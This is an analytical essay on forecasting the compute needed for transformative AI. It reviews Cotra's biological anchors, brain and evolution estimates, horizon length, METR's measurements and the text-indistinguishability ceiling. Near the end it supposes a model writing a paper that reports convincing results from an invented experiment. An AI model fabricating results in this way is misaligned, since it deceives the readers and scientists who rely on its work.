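By 2026 AI systems could do things that very few people can. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in a single batch. Other systems translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them.

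The effect on the economy has been much smaller. World output is growing at roughly 3% a year, which is no faster than before these systems existed and about a tenth of the rate Cotra's test requires.

Slow adoption or bottlenecks could explain this. If adoption is the problem, existing models might be closer to transformative than they look, and the growth figures are weak evidence of where the threshold lies. If bottlenecks are the problem, the models still lack something essential and fall short of the threshold. The two explanations are easiest to tell apart where people already use AI heavily.

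AI research is one of them. METR, which tests AI systems' abilities, notes that merged lines of code at Anthropic rose eightfold with one of the company's Claude models, while staff estimated their own productivity gain at around fourfold. It warns against relying on either figure. More code doesn't have to mean much more finished work. Suppose writing code is a third of the work of producing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree. With σ at 0.5, the production function above gives only about 40% more programs for an eightfold rise in code.

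In July 2026 METR compared AI agents with people in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents were better value than people only up to a budget of $3,000 at most, or a gain of about 1%. Two older models found no real improvements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found some, but METR judged the overall gains modest. METR tested only agents working alone, and people working with agents might do considerably better.

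The difference between the older and newer models suggests that this limit is moving. METR expects that the returns to spending on agents will eventually stop falling off faster than the returns to spending on people. People would then not overtake agents at any budget.

These results come from a single field, but they point to bottlenecks more than to slow adoption. They suggest that AI can prove new theorems and multiply a company's code output without being transformative, if people still have to do much of the surrounding work. This fits Cotra's view that a transformative model needs to cover a wide range of what people do. It doesn't show that the model must match a human worker at everything, because no system yet comes close enough to test that.

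The low end of *GATE*'s compute scale looks too high, however. Epoch AI puts the largest training run at the beginning of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the largest run of October 2026 would be about 3 × 10^27 effective FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the level at which *GATE* automates the first new tasks. Yet AI was able to take on large programming jobs with far less compute than the default settings imply, although programming is such a small part of the world's wage bill that automating it would hardly change the total share.

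## Estimating the cost of a human-like model from the brain

To get a ceiling from this argument, we need an estimate of C, the cost of training a human-like model. In 2020 nobody had trained anything close to one, so Cotra started with the human brain, the only thing that could already do a remote worker's job. She estimated how much computation a brain performs, how much more or less a model would need, and how much experience it would take to train a network of that size.

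### The brain's computation

For the first figure, Cotra relied on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* by Carlsmith (2020), a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%.

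Carlsmith gave the most weight to estimates that add up the computation needed to imitate what each part of the brain does. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. If imitating one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, imitating the whole brain takes between 10^13 and 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He found a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, assumes 10^15 synapses, one signal a second and one FLOP per signal, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of that range on a log scale.

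Another method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusted this method less because it is unclear what the visual cortex does, and the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain. He also looked briefly at how much information parts of the brain send one another.

Carlsmith's remaining method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation worth a FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't consider the method conclusive, but he thought matching the brain was unlikely to require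 more than this.

These are all estimates of how much computation would be enough, so they can serve as a ceiling even though a cleverer program might need much less. A bigger concern is that Carlsmith counted only arithmetic and assumed ample memory and fast connections between chips, which are often the real constraint. He also warned that he is not a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

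### From a brain to a model

Cotra starts from an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, lowers it because a transformative model could be less capable than a human, and raises it because the model would be less well designed than the brain. The result is 10^16 FLOP/s for a transformative model. Only the design adjustment applies to a human-like model, so it would run on about 10^17 FLOP/s, a hundred times the estimate for the brain.

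The two orders of magnitude for poor design are based on comparisons between machines and organisms. Cotra used a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, which found that artefacts typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and are 1,000 to 100,000 times as expensive to manufacture. She likened the FLOP/s needed to run a model to an artefact's energy use, and the FLOP needed to train it to the artefact's manufacturing cost.

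Comparisons of this kind are hard to make well. A dialysis machine draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or 170 watts on average. If kidneys use energy in proportion to their weight, they need about half a watt, and the machine uses some 300 times as much. But kidneys actually use around 7 to 10% of the body's energy at rest, far more than their share by weight, so the machine uses only 20 to 30 times as much. Solar panels turn light into energy slightly more efficiently than leaves do, but a panel takes about 4,000 days to generate as much energy as its price would buy, while the fastest-growing water plants double in half a day. Depending on the measure, a solar panel is either a little better than a plant or nearly 10,000 times worse.

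The sample also leaves out the worst cases, because nobody builds an artificial organ that would need a thousand times the power of the real one.

*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021) raises a more basic objection, that the penalty counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate is already in FLOP/s, a unit for human-made machines. By Byrnes's rough figures, chips that perform 10^15 FLOP/s draw about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. It would make no sense to multiply that by another thousand on the grounds that artefacts in general are a thousand times worse than organisms. He expects the correction to lower the estimate instead, since a programmer who understands what a circuit does needn't simulate its neurons. For example, one line of code that computes a sine wave can do the job of thirty neurons passing a wave of activity around a loop.

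Byrnes seems right about the evidence, but Cotra's penalty could still be correct. She meant it to cover clumsy network designs, which might need more arithmetic than the brain's algorithm however good the chips are. Dialysis machines and solar panels are weak evidence about network designs, because they show how much energy devices waste. The penalty of two orders of magnitude is therefore closer to a guess than a measurement. Without it, a human-like model would run on 10^15 FLOP/s and take several thousand times less compute to train.

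### From the size of the model to the cost of training

Cotra's formula for training compute is

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per second at human speed, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, each lasting one horizon. K and α describe how the amount of data needed grows with the model's size. Cotra's central values are 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α.

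Cotra estimated the model's parameter count, P, from the FLOP/s it runs on, F. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. To keep up with human speech, reading and reaction times, a model would need to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and Cotra settled on about 30. A model that runs on 10^16 FLOP/s then has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

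With these values the model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, roughly two per parameter. Multiplying this by 10^16 FLOP/s gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for every second of horizon. Cotra divided the possible values of H into three ranges, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and made a separate estimate for each range instead of using one central value.

| Effective horizon length | Middle of the range | Formula with central values (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Cotra's median scaled up to a human-like model (FLOP) |
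|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 1 to 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |
| Medium: 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^36 |
| Long: 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 | 6 × 10^39 |

The last column gives the upper bound. A human-like model is ten times the size of Cotra's transformative model, so it performs ten times as many FLOP per second and needs 10^0.8 (about 6.3) times as many data points. Training it therefore takes about 63 times as much compute.

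Her medians come from multiplying whole probability distributions, so they needn't match the formula's results exactly. But the mismatch is surprisingly uneven, about twentyfold for short horizons and twofold for long ones. Epoch AI's summary of her report gives slightly different medians of 10^32 for short horizons and 10^37 for long ones. None of these figures is reliable to better than an order of magnitude.

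Errors in the brain estimate matter more because model size enters the formula twice, as F and through P. An error of one order of magnitude in size therefore becomes an error of 1.8 orders of magnitude in training compute. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, which becomes about seven for training compute. If the brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s, every figure in the table would rise by nearly 11 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI has criticised Cotra's model for having so many adjustable quantities and therefore such a broad range of answers.

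Estimates of the exponent relating training data to parameters have also changed since 2020. According to *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, published measurements vary a lot, and the most careful one for language models gave 1 rather than 0.8. That measurement came from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a network the size of GPT-3, Cotra's formula gives 1.7 trillion data points. OpenAI used 300 billion, and by the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter it should have used about 3.5 trillion. For a network of 3 × 10^14 parameters, the Chinchilla rule gives nine times as much data as Cotra assumed, and so nine times the training compute.

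This increase is odd because Chinchilla made training more efficient. DeepMind showed that a smaller network trained on more data could outperform a larger one trained with the same compute. The estimate goes up only because the formula takes the network's size from the brain and holds it fixed. Someone who thinks the model has to match the brain's performance, but not its size, could assume a smaller network and get a lower estimate.

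### How long a model has to wait for feedback

The choice of horizon alone shifts Cotra's median estimate by seven orders of magnitude. The argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly present methods learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while a professional player trains for a few years. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading, and in 2020 it was much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. An employer could not use a worker who needed that much experience to learn each new task.

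Cotra doubted that anybody could write a much better learning procedure by hand. She expected ordinary training to produce a model with its own, faster way of learning, which is called meta-learning. Developers can find out which of two similar models is better at learning a trade only by letting both learn it, which could take months at human speed. Natural selection involves a similar delay, since it can act on an animal's ability to learn only over the course of the animal's life. Cotra therefore took horizons of months or years as the "naive" default.

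She tested the idea on a smaller problem: training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do, in about an hour each. She guessed that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP/s. The formula then gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. That cost would explain why nobody had trained such a model by 2020, although there could be explanations other than a long horizon.

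The horizon could be much shorter than the task for several reasons. To handle a customer-service call that lasts a few minutes, a model mostly has to learn to produce sensible English, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. People can also reward behaviour before its benefits appear. For example, a child can learn to brush her teeth from her parents' approval, without waiting to see what the dentist finds. Finally, a long decision can be made up of short reasoning steps that a model can learn separately.

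OpenAI's program for the game DOTA, for example, reached a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game takes about 20. Its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

Any realistic training run would mix horizons, so the formula uses an average. If 1% of the data points last a year and the rest last a second, the average is nearly four days, almost all of it due to the 1%. Cotra also tried a model in which a share q of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody knows which value is closer to the truth, and researchers Cotra spoke to disagreed about whether short or long tasks would dominate.

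The human genome might limit how much of the learning needs long horizons. It holds about 750 megabytes, so whatever evolution learned over whole lifetimes had to fit in it. If a model needs only about as much long-horizon data as a network with 750 million parameters would, the median falls to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, some 30,000 times less than Cotra's long-horizon figure. She gave this "genome anchor" a probability of 10%. One reason for doubt was that the same reasoning implied somebody could already have trained the video-game learner for a few million dollars, but nobody had.

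Experiments could in principle settle some of this, but *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that world-class teams have probably got many of the relevant measurements wrong, and questions whether horizon length should be used to forecast at all. The formula may also be too simple, because some of the data a model needs may not depend on how long it waits for feedback. Multiplying all of the data by H would then overestimate the cost.

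### The cost of one human lifetime

People become capable workers with far less than 10^31 FLOP. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP in total, only ten times as much as AlphaStar's training run. Cotra's lifetime anchor is the hypothesis that training a transformative model takes roughly this much computation.

She raised the 10^24 FLOP estimate by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27. Existing models needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and babies may start with knowledge from evolution, such as a feel for faces or for how objects move. The comparison with manufacturing costs also suggested a penalty of three to five orders of magnitude, and she chose three "somewhat arbitrarily". After she ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already used without result, the median rose to about 10^28.

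Even so, she gave the lifetime anchor a probability of only 5%. It would fit her formula only if the model ran on perhaps a ten-thousandth as much computation as she expected and learned from feedback every few seconds, or if a large model could learn from far less data than any existing one. The hypothesis also implied a good chance that $30 million to $1 billion of computation would have been enough to train a transformative model in 2020. Many companies could have afforded that, and the model would have been worth vastly more, but nobody had built one.

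Byrnes defends the anchor by assuming a scenario that Cotra had set aside, in which human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is quite unlike today's neural networks, that people could understand, and that nobody has yet discovered. In that scenario, GPT-3's data needs are irrelevant, because a program that learns as the brain does should need about as much experience as a brain. The scenario would also explain why companies haven't built such a program. On these assumptions, he gives a probability of more than about 25% that training would cost less than $10 million and that industrial systems would follow within ten years of the discovery. He says he doesn't exactly believe the assumptions.

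Byrnes's answer to the argument from money is sound, but it changes what his figure of 10^24 means. Cotra's requirement excludes a discovery of this size, while Byrnes's figure is the compute needed after such a discovery. It can serve as an upper limit only once the discovery has been made, and it doesn't help predict when that will happen.

### Training runs since 2020

The largest training runs with published estimates have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the computation of a human lifetime, half of the 10^27 FLOP that Cotra got with her three-order-of-magnitude penalty, and about a twentieth of her final median for the lifetime anchor.

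But her figures are for 2020 methods, which have since improved. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post, compares her assumptions with Epoch AI's data and finds that algorithmic progress was her biggest error. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers and adjusted its result downwards, and later research found that progress is faster on harder tasks. She had also said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

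Threefold gains each year for five years multiply effective compute by about 240. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 2025 methods is therefore equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. At Cotra's rate of progress, it would be equivalent to only 2 × 10^27. The higher figure is based on better data, but that data comes from tasks that models can already do, and the gains might not fully carry over to a human-like model.

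If the higher figure is right, developers have exceeded the lifetime anchor's median by a factor of ten, yet the world economy is still growing at its old rate. That counts against the lifetime anchor as a claim about neural networks, but not against Byrnes's version, since none of these runs used the unknown algorithm.

Cotra's next median, 10^31 FLOP for a transformative model with a short horizon, is about a hundred times larger. According to the same post, effective compute has been growing about elevenfold a year. At that pace, a training run could reach 10^31 FLOP around 2027 and the short-horizon ceiling, 6 × 10^32, around 2029. Reaching the long-horizon ceiling would require this pace to last more than ten years, and physical compute alone would have to grow several hundred thousandfold, which is hard to imagine anybody paying for.

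### METR's time horizons

METR's similarly named "time horizon" is a different measure. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026, METR estimated that the best model it had tested had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is about the longest its tasks can measure reliably.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares METR's results with Cotra's three ranges. It rules out the range of seconds, since models already do most tasks of that length without being transformative. It also argues that years are probably unnecessary, because employees who stay at a company for less than a year still do valuable work.

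Cotra's horizon describes how a model is trained, while METR's describes what the finished model can do, so the conclusion about seconds does not follow. A language model gets most of its feedback after every word. If such a model can do a day's programming, then training on very short horizons has led to success on much longer tasks, which is what the short-horizon estimate requires. METR's results are therefore mild evidence for that estimate. A short-horizon run well above 10^31 effective FLOP that produced no transformative model would count against it, but by the figures above nobody has yet done a run that large.

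The evidence is only mild because developers now also train models on long tasks, with feedback at the end, and they don't publish what share of the training these tasks make up. The average horizon could still be short. If one data point in a million lasted a day and the rest lasted a second, the average would be about 1.1 seconds, yet a run with 6.5 × 10^14 data points would include 650 million day-long attempts.

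METR's tasks also don't test learning on the job, the ability that made Cotra expect long horizons. Most are well-defined pieces of software work that a model can finish with the skills it already has. A human remote worker spends months getting to know a company, its customers and its habits, and improves along the way. We can't tell from a score of 16 hours whether a model can do that, or how long the delay before feedback would have to be in training for it to learn how.

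## Two ceilings that do not assume a brain-sized network: evolution and human text

Cotra's main estimates depend heavily on how large a network a human-like model needs, and nobody knows that to within a factor of ten. Two other methods put a ceiling on the computation needed for training without assuming a network size. One starts from evolution, which produced human brains by trial and error, so a search that uses as much computation should be able to do the same. The other starts from the text people write. If readers can't tell a model's work from a person's, the model can presumably replace that person, and measured trends in language models give an estimate of how much training that would take.

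### The computation of evolution

For the evolution anchor, the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons, Cotra multiplies three rough figures:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago, or 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds down. Most animals are tiny. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes (very small worms) are alive at any time, and the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses. At roughly one FLOP per synapse per second, the world's nematodes perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. Today's seven billion people perform nearly as many, 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, but there were no people for nearly all of those 600 million years. She therefore treats the average animal as a nematode.

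This ceiling applies directly to a human-like model, because evolution produced brains that can do a remote worker's job. It also depends less on how much computation a synapse is assumed to represent. Raising that figure tenfold raises the evolution estimate tenfold, but raises the estimate for a brain-sized network about 63-fold.

Cotra gave a 10% chance that a transformative model would need more than this with 2020 methods. She thought 25% was defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. Her main reason was that AI had needed so little computation so far. AlphaStar's training run took about 10^23 FLOP, which on her figures equals a hundredth of a second of evolution, so by that standard it should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) makes the same comparison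 for GPT-4, whose estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP equals about two seconds of evolution.

The comparison is fair for AlphaStar's reflexes and tactics but weaker for GPT-4, because GPT-4 learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

### Other counts of the same quantity

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP may be too low to be a ceiling, because other estimates of evolution's computation are higher. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) starts from 10^19 insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5. It then multiplies by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so simulating all of them for a billion years would take 3 × 10^44 FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's figure.

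Simulating neurons more realistically would take far more compute. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a machine running at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. The low end looks like a mistake, because the coarsest simulation they mention takes about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^34 FLOP/s and a total of 3 × 10^41 FLOP. If so, Cotra's figure is slightly below their range. She could reply that a search for intelligence only has to reproduce what neurons do, not their chemistry, which favours the lower estimates.

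Ege Erdil, whose notes Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, instead estimates evolution's computation from energy. He uses Landauer's principle to convert the 4 × 10^24 joules that the Earth absorbs from the sun each year into a maximum number of computations. He then reduces that number by about 11 orders of magnitude, mainly because physical systems are much less efficient than the limit and most sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. That leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

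Ahuja and Schmidt replace the physical limit with the efficiency of a human body, measured as the brain's FLOP/s per joule of food. They argue that the average joule reaching the Earth is used for less computing than a joule consumed by a person, so the result should still be an upper limit. They recommend a figure of 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, less than a fifth of Cotra's.

This figure shouldn't carry much weight. Their results table gives 1.67 × 10^40 as the upper limit and 1.79 × 10^37 as the best guess, so the recommended number may be a mixture of the two. The method as they describe it also gives a very different answer. A body that uses 100 watts to support 10^15 FLOP/s gets 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and the Earth absorbed about 4 × 10^33 joules in a billion years. Multiplying these gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP, about two million times the published result. Some further reduction must explain the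 difference, but their report doesn't describe it. They published the report as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked.

A rough estimate based only on the energy available to animals is closer to Cotra's. Plants capture about 10^14 watts. If a tenth of that reached animals, and a tenth of the animals' share went to their nervous systems, the resulting 10^12 watts would support 5 × 10^25 FLOP/s at the human brain's efficiency, five times her figure. Both fractions are guesses.

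### The cost of simulating a world

The neuron counts all leave out the environment. An animal's brain responds to what it sees and touches, so a simulation of natural selection has to include food, predators and a body as well as neurons.

Ahuja and Schmidt took two examples from the forecaster Nuño Sempere. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a computer that simulates the Earth's atmosphere performs about 4 × 10^13. Running either for 10^16 seconds would add at most 4 × 10^29 FLOP, a negligible fraction of 10^41. But a Minecraft world on one home computer can't hold 10^21 animals, and giving every worm its own copy would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP. A blogger proposed simulating every atom at one FLOP per second and got 10^60 FLOP, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is probably still much too low for a simulation of atoms.

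The compute needed to simulate the environment depends on how detailed it must be. Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s, spread over the Earth's surface, is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. Doubling her total would provide a computer able to run Minecraft for every 25 square metres of the planet. That might be enough for deer and wolves, but each plot would also contain about 50 million worms, which might need a more detailed simulation.

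Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a simulated world has to resemble nature. AI programs already learn in very abstract settings, such as symbolic mathematics and simple games. Testing an animal's abilities might also take far fewer operations than simulating its whole life. A purpose-built environment could reward abstract reasoning rather than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight.

That seems plausible, but the ceiling would lose some of its appeal because the estimate would no longer rest on what evolution actually took. Natural selection produced intelligence on Earth, but nobody has shown that it can do so in a simple game. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to define the least detailed world that would be enough, and gave up partly for this reason.

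Besides the environment, the estimate omits the information processing that cells did before there were neurons. Cotra accepts that for the earliest animals, simulating DNA might take more computation than simulating nervous systems. She could have lowered her estimate because people should be able to improve on natural selection, but she left it at 10^41, partly as a crude allowance for omissions like these.

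### How much of the search was wasted

The savings could be very large, because evolution was not selecting for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and that learning is worth little to an animal that will probably die young. Much of natural selection went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, but a programmer could leave most of this out.

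Cotra adds that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, which has nothing to do with searching efficiently. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can drown in a flood. A programmer could instead give every candidate the same well-designed test.

Nobody knows how much these improvements would save, but Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 10 orders of magnitude would keep the total below 10^41 even if the simulation included a separate Minecraft world for every worm, but saving 5 would not.

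### Whether evolution was lucky

A deeper problem with using evolution as a ceiling is that our own existence may be little evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect. If human-level intelligence evolves on one in a million planets like Earth, producing it by rerunning evolution would take about a million attempts, and the expected compute would be 10^47 FLOP instead of 10^41.

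Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles for reasoning about this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers of some kind, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also favour theories on which more observers exist.

Suppose a fair coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. A woman finds she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, heads is a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be after tails. Adding self-indication makes tails a hundred times as likely before she learns where she is, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel, leaving her at even odds.

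Self-indication strongly supports the evolution ceiling. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so self-indication makes easy evolution up to 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution. But it also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that we live in one, so many people would rather not base an estimate of training requirements on it.

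Under self-sampling alone, our existence is not evidence about how hard it is to evolve intelligence, because all evolved observers come from planets where evolution succeeded. Other facts about Earth can still count as evidence, as long as observers weren't bound to find them. For example, several lines of animals became intelligent separately. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, though our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows, which are only distantly related to humans and octopuses, have the same abilities. Evolving that level of intelligence from a simple nervous system is therefore probably not very hard.

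This evidence has gaps for both the origin of nervous systems and human-level intelligence. Nervous systems evolved only once, as far as anyone knows, so their origin could have taken extraordinary luck. No other living species has reached the human level, although people may have prevented that by driving their closest relatives to extinction.

The timing of evolution is evidence about the number of lucky steps. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Three of the locks take 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick on average. Among people who succeed, each of these three takes about a quarter to a third of an hour, and about as much time is usually left at the end. With more hard locks, less time tends to be left.

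Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the planet might have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion. If a planet completes n hard steps within its habitable period, the chance that it completes them within the first fraction f of that period is f^n. For Earth, f is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, about 21% of such planets would finish as early as Earth did. With 20, only about 1% would, and hundreds of hard steps are practically ruled out.

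But we can't tell from the timing how hard each step was. In the analogy, if we hear only from people who opened the lock within an hour, a lock that takes a million years on average looks just like one that takes ten hours.

Erdil estimated how much luck raises the evolution ceiling, using a model of Hanson's in which about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he concluded that luck adds at most six orders of magnitude. It adds far fewer than 20 orders because one long run is much more likely to succeed than many short ones. The chance of completing n hard steps grows roughly as the nth power of the time available. With Hanson's median of six steps, a run 2,000 times longer makes up for odds of one in 10^20. With only three steps, the run has to be about five million times longer.

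Luck also matters only for steps that a programmer would have to repeat. If the hard steps were the origin of life and of complex cells, a simulation that started with working neurons would skip them. If Hanson's odds are about right, that leaves a ceiling somewhere between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP before any savings, but those odds are very uncertain.

### From predicting text to replacing the writer

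The second ceiling uses evidence from neural networks. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers can forecast the loss quite well from the size of a training run, but the loss doesn't measure what the model can do. *The Direct Approach* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposes a way to interpret it.

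Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. The rest, the excess loss, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones for human writing. DeepMind fitted this formula to its training runs for Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/P^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss of a perfect predictor, and the other two terms are the excess. If developers divide their compute C between parameters and data as well as possible, the excess loss is

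R = 814 × (C/6)^-0.154

Each hundredfold increase in compute therefore halves it.

Now imagine a judge who reads a text and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. An ideal judge knows how probable each token would be from either source. Each token of human text then adds R, on average, to the logarithm of the odds that a person wrote it. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, whose logarithm is 2.2, so 2.2/R tokens are enough. Real judges are much worse than this. If they need s times as many tokens, the compute at which they can no longer identify a text of k tokens is

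C = 6 × (370 × k/s)^6.51

According to *Now this is forecasting*, an explainer on the method, Epoch AI took human-level performance at scientific tasks as the threshold for transformative AI. For a scientific paper of perhaps 10,000 tokens, the formula gives about 10^37 FLOP if human judges need ten times as many tokens as an ideal judge.

To see why this would be enough, suppose a journal receives papers from a scientist and from a model, and expert readers who check the reasoning can't tell which is which. The model's papers can't be noticeably worse, because then the readers could tell them apart. An employer who wants such papers could therefore use the model instead of the scientist.

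Doing a job also doesn't require writing that is indistinguishable from a human's, which is why the method gives an upper bound. Readers could spot a model that used semicolons oddly or knew far more chemistry than any one person, but neither trait would make it a worse chemist. *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the forum post that introduced the approach, gives about 10^40 FLOP as a "reasonable hard upper bound" with 2022 methods and between 10^30 and 10^35 as a central estimate, and calls the framework very speculative.

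A reader of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* later complained that the method makes upper-bound assumptions but treats the result as a forecast. The reply gave the author's own estimate, which was lower and centred on 10^32 FLOP using 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

### How firm the text ceiling is

Because the exponent is 6.51, doubling the length of the text multiplies the compute by about 90. The result also depends on the constants in DeepMind's published formula. In 2024 Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues found that the formula fitted DeepMind's own data poorly, and they estimated new constants, which give 1.82 + 482/P^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366. The table repeats the calculation for a 10,000-token paper with both sets of constants.

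| How many times slower the judge is than an ideal one | Compute with the 2022 constants (FLOP) | Compute with the 2024 constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^43 | 6 × 10^39 |
| 10 | 10^37 | 10^34 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^28 |

The revision lowers the ceiling by two to four orders of magnitude, and the choice of judge changes it by more than ten. The training runs used to fit these formulas all used less than 10^24 FLOP, so a figure of 10^37 FLOP assumes the curve holds for another 13 orders of magnitude. A run of that size would also need about 6 × 10^19 tokens of text, far more than people have written.

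A small error in the constant would also matter. If the best possible loss is 0.01 lower than the formula assumes, a model that followed the curve would always have an excess loss of at least 0.01. A judge ten times slower than an ideal one could still identify the model after about 2,200 tokens.

A model with low loss can also still do bad work, because loss measures how well the model predicts human text, which isn't quite the same as how good its own text is. Suppose a proof has one crucial step that people always get right and the model gets right half the time. Seeing the correct step adds only 0.7 to the logarithm of the judge's odds, well short of the 2.2 needed for 90% confidence. The model passes the formula's test even though half of its proofs are wrong. To guarantee that a model's success rate is within ten percentage points of a person's, the excess loss over the whole text would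 have to be at most 0.02 instead of 2.2. With an ideal judge and the 2022 constants, that takes 13 more orders of magnitude of compute.

A model could also write a scientific paper that reports convincing results from an invented experiment, and no reader could tell without repeating the work. Such a paper would be useless as science, even if it were indistinguishable from a human scientist's. To produce useful science, the model must imitate the scientist's laboratory work too, deciding what to try next after seeing real results.

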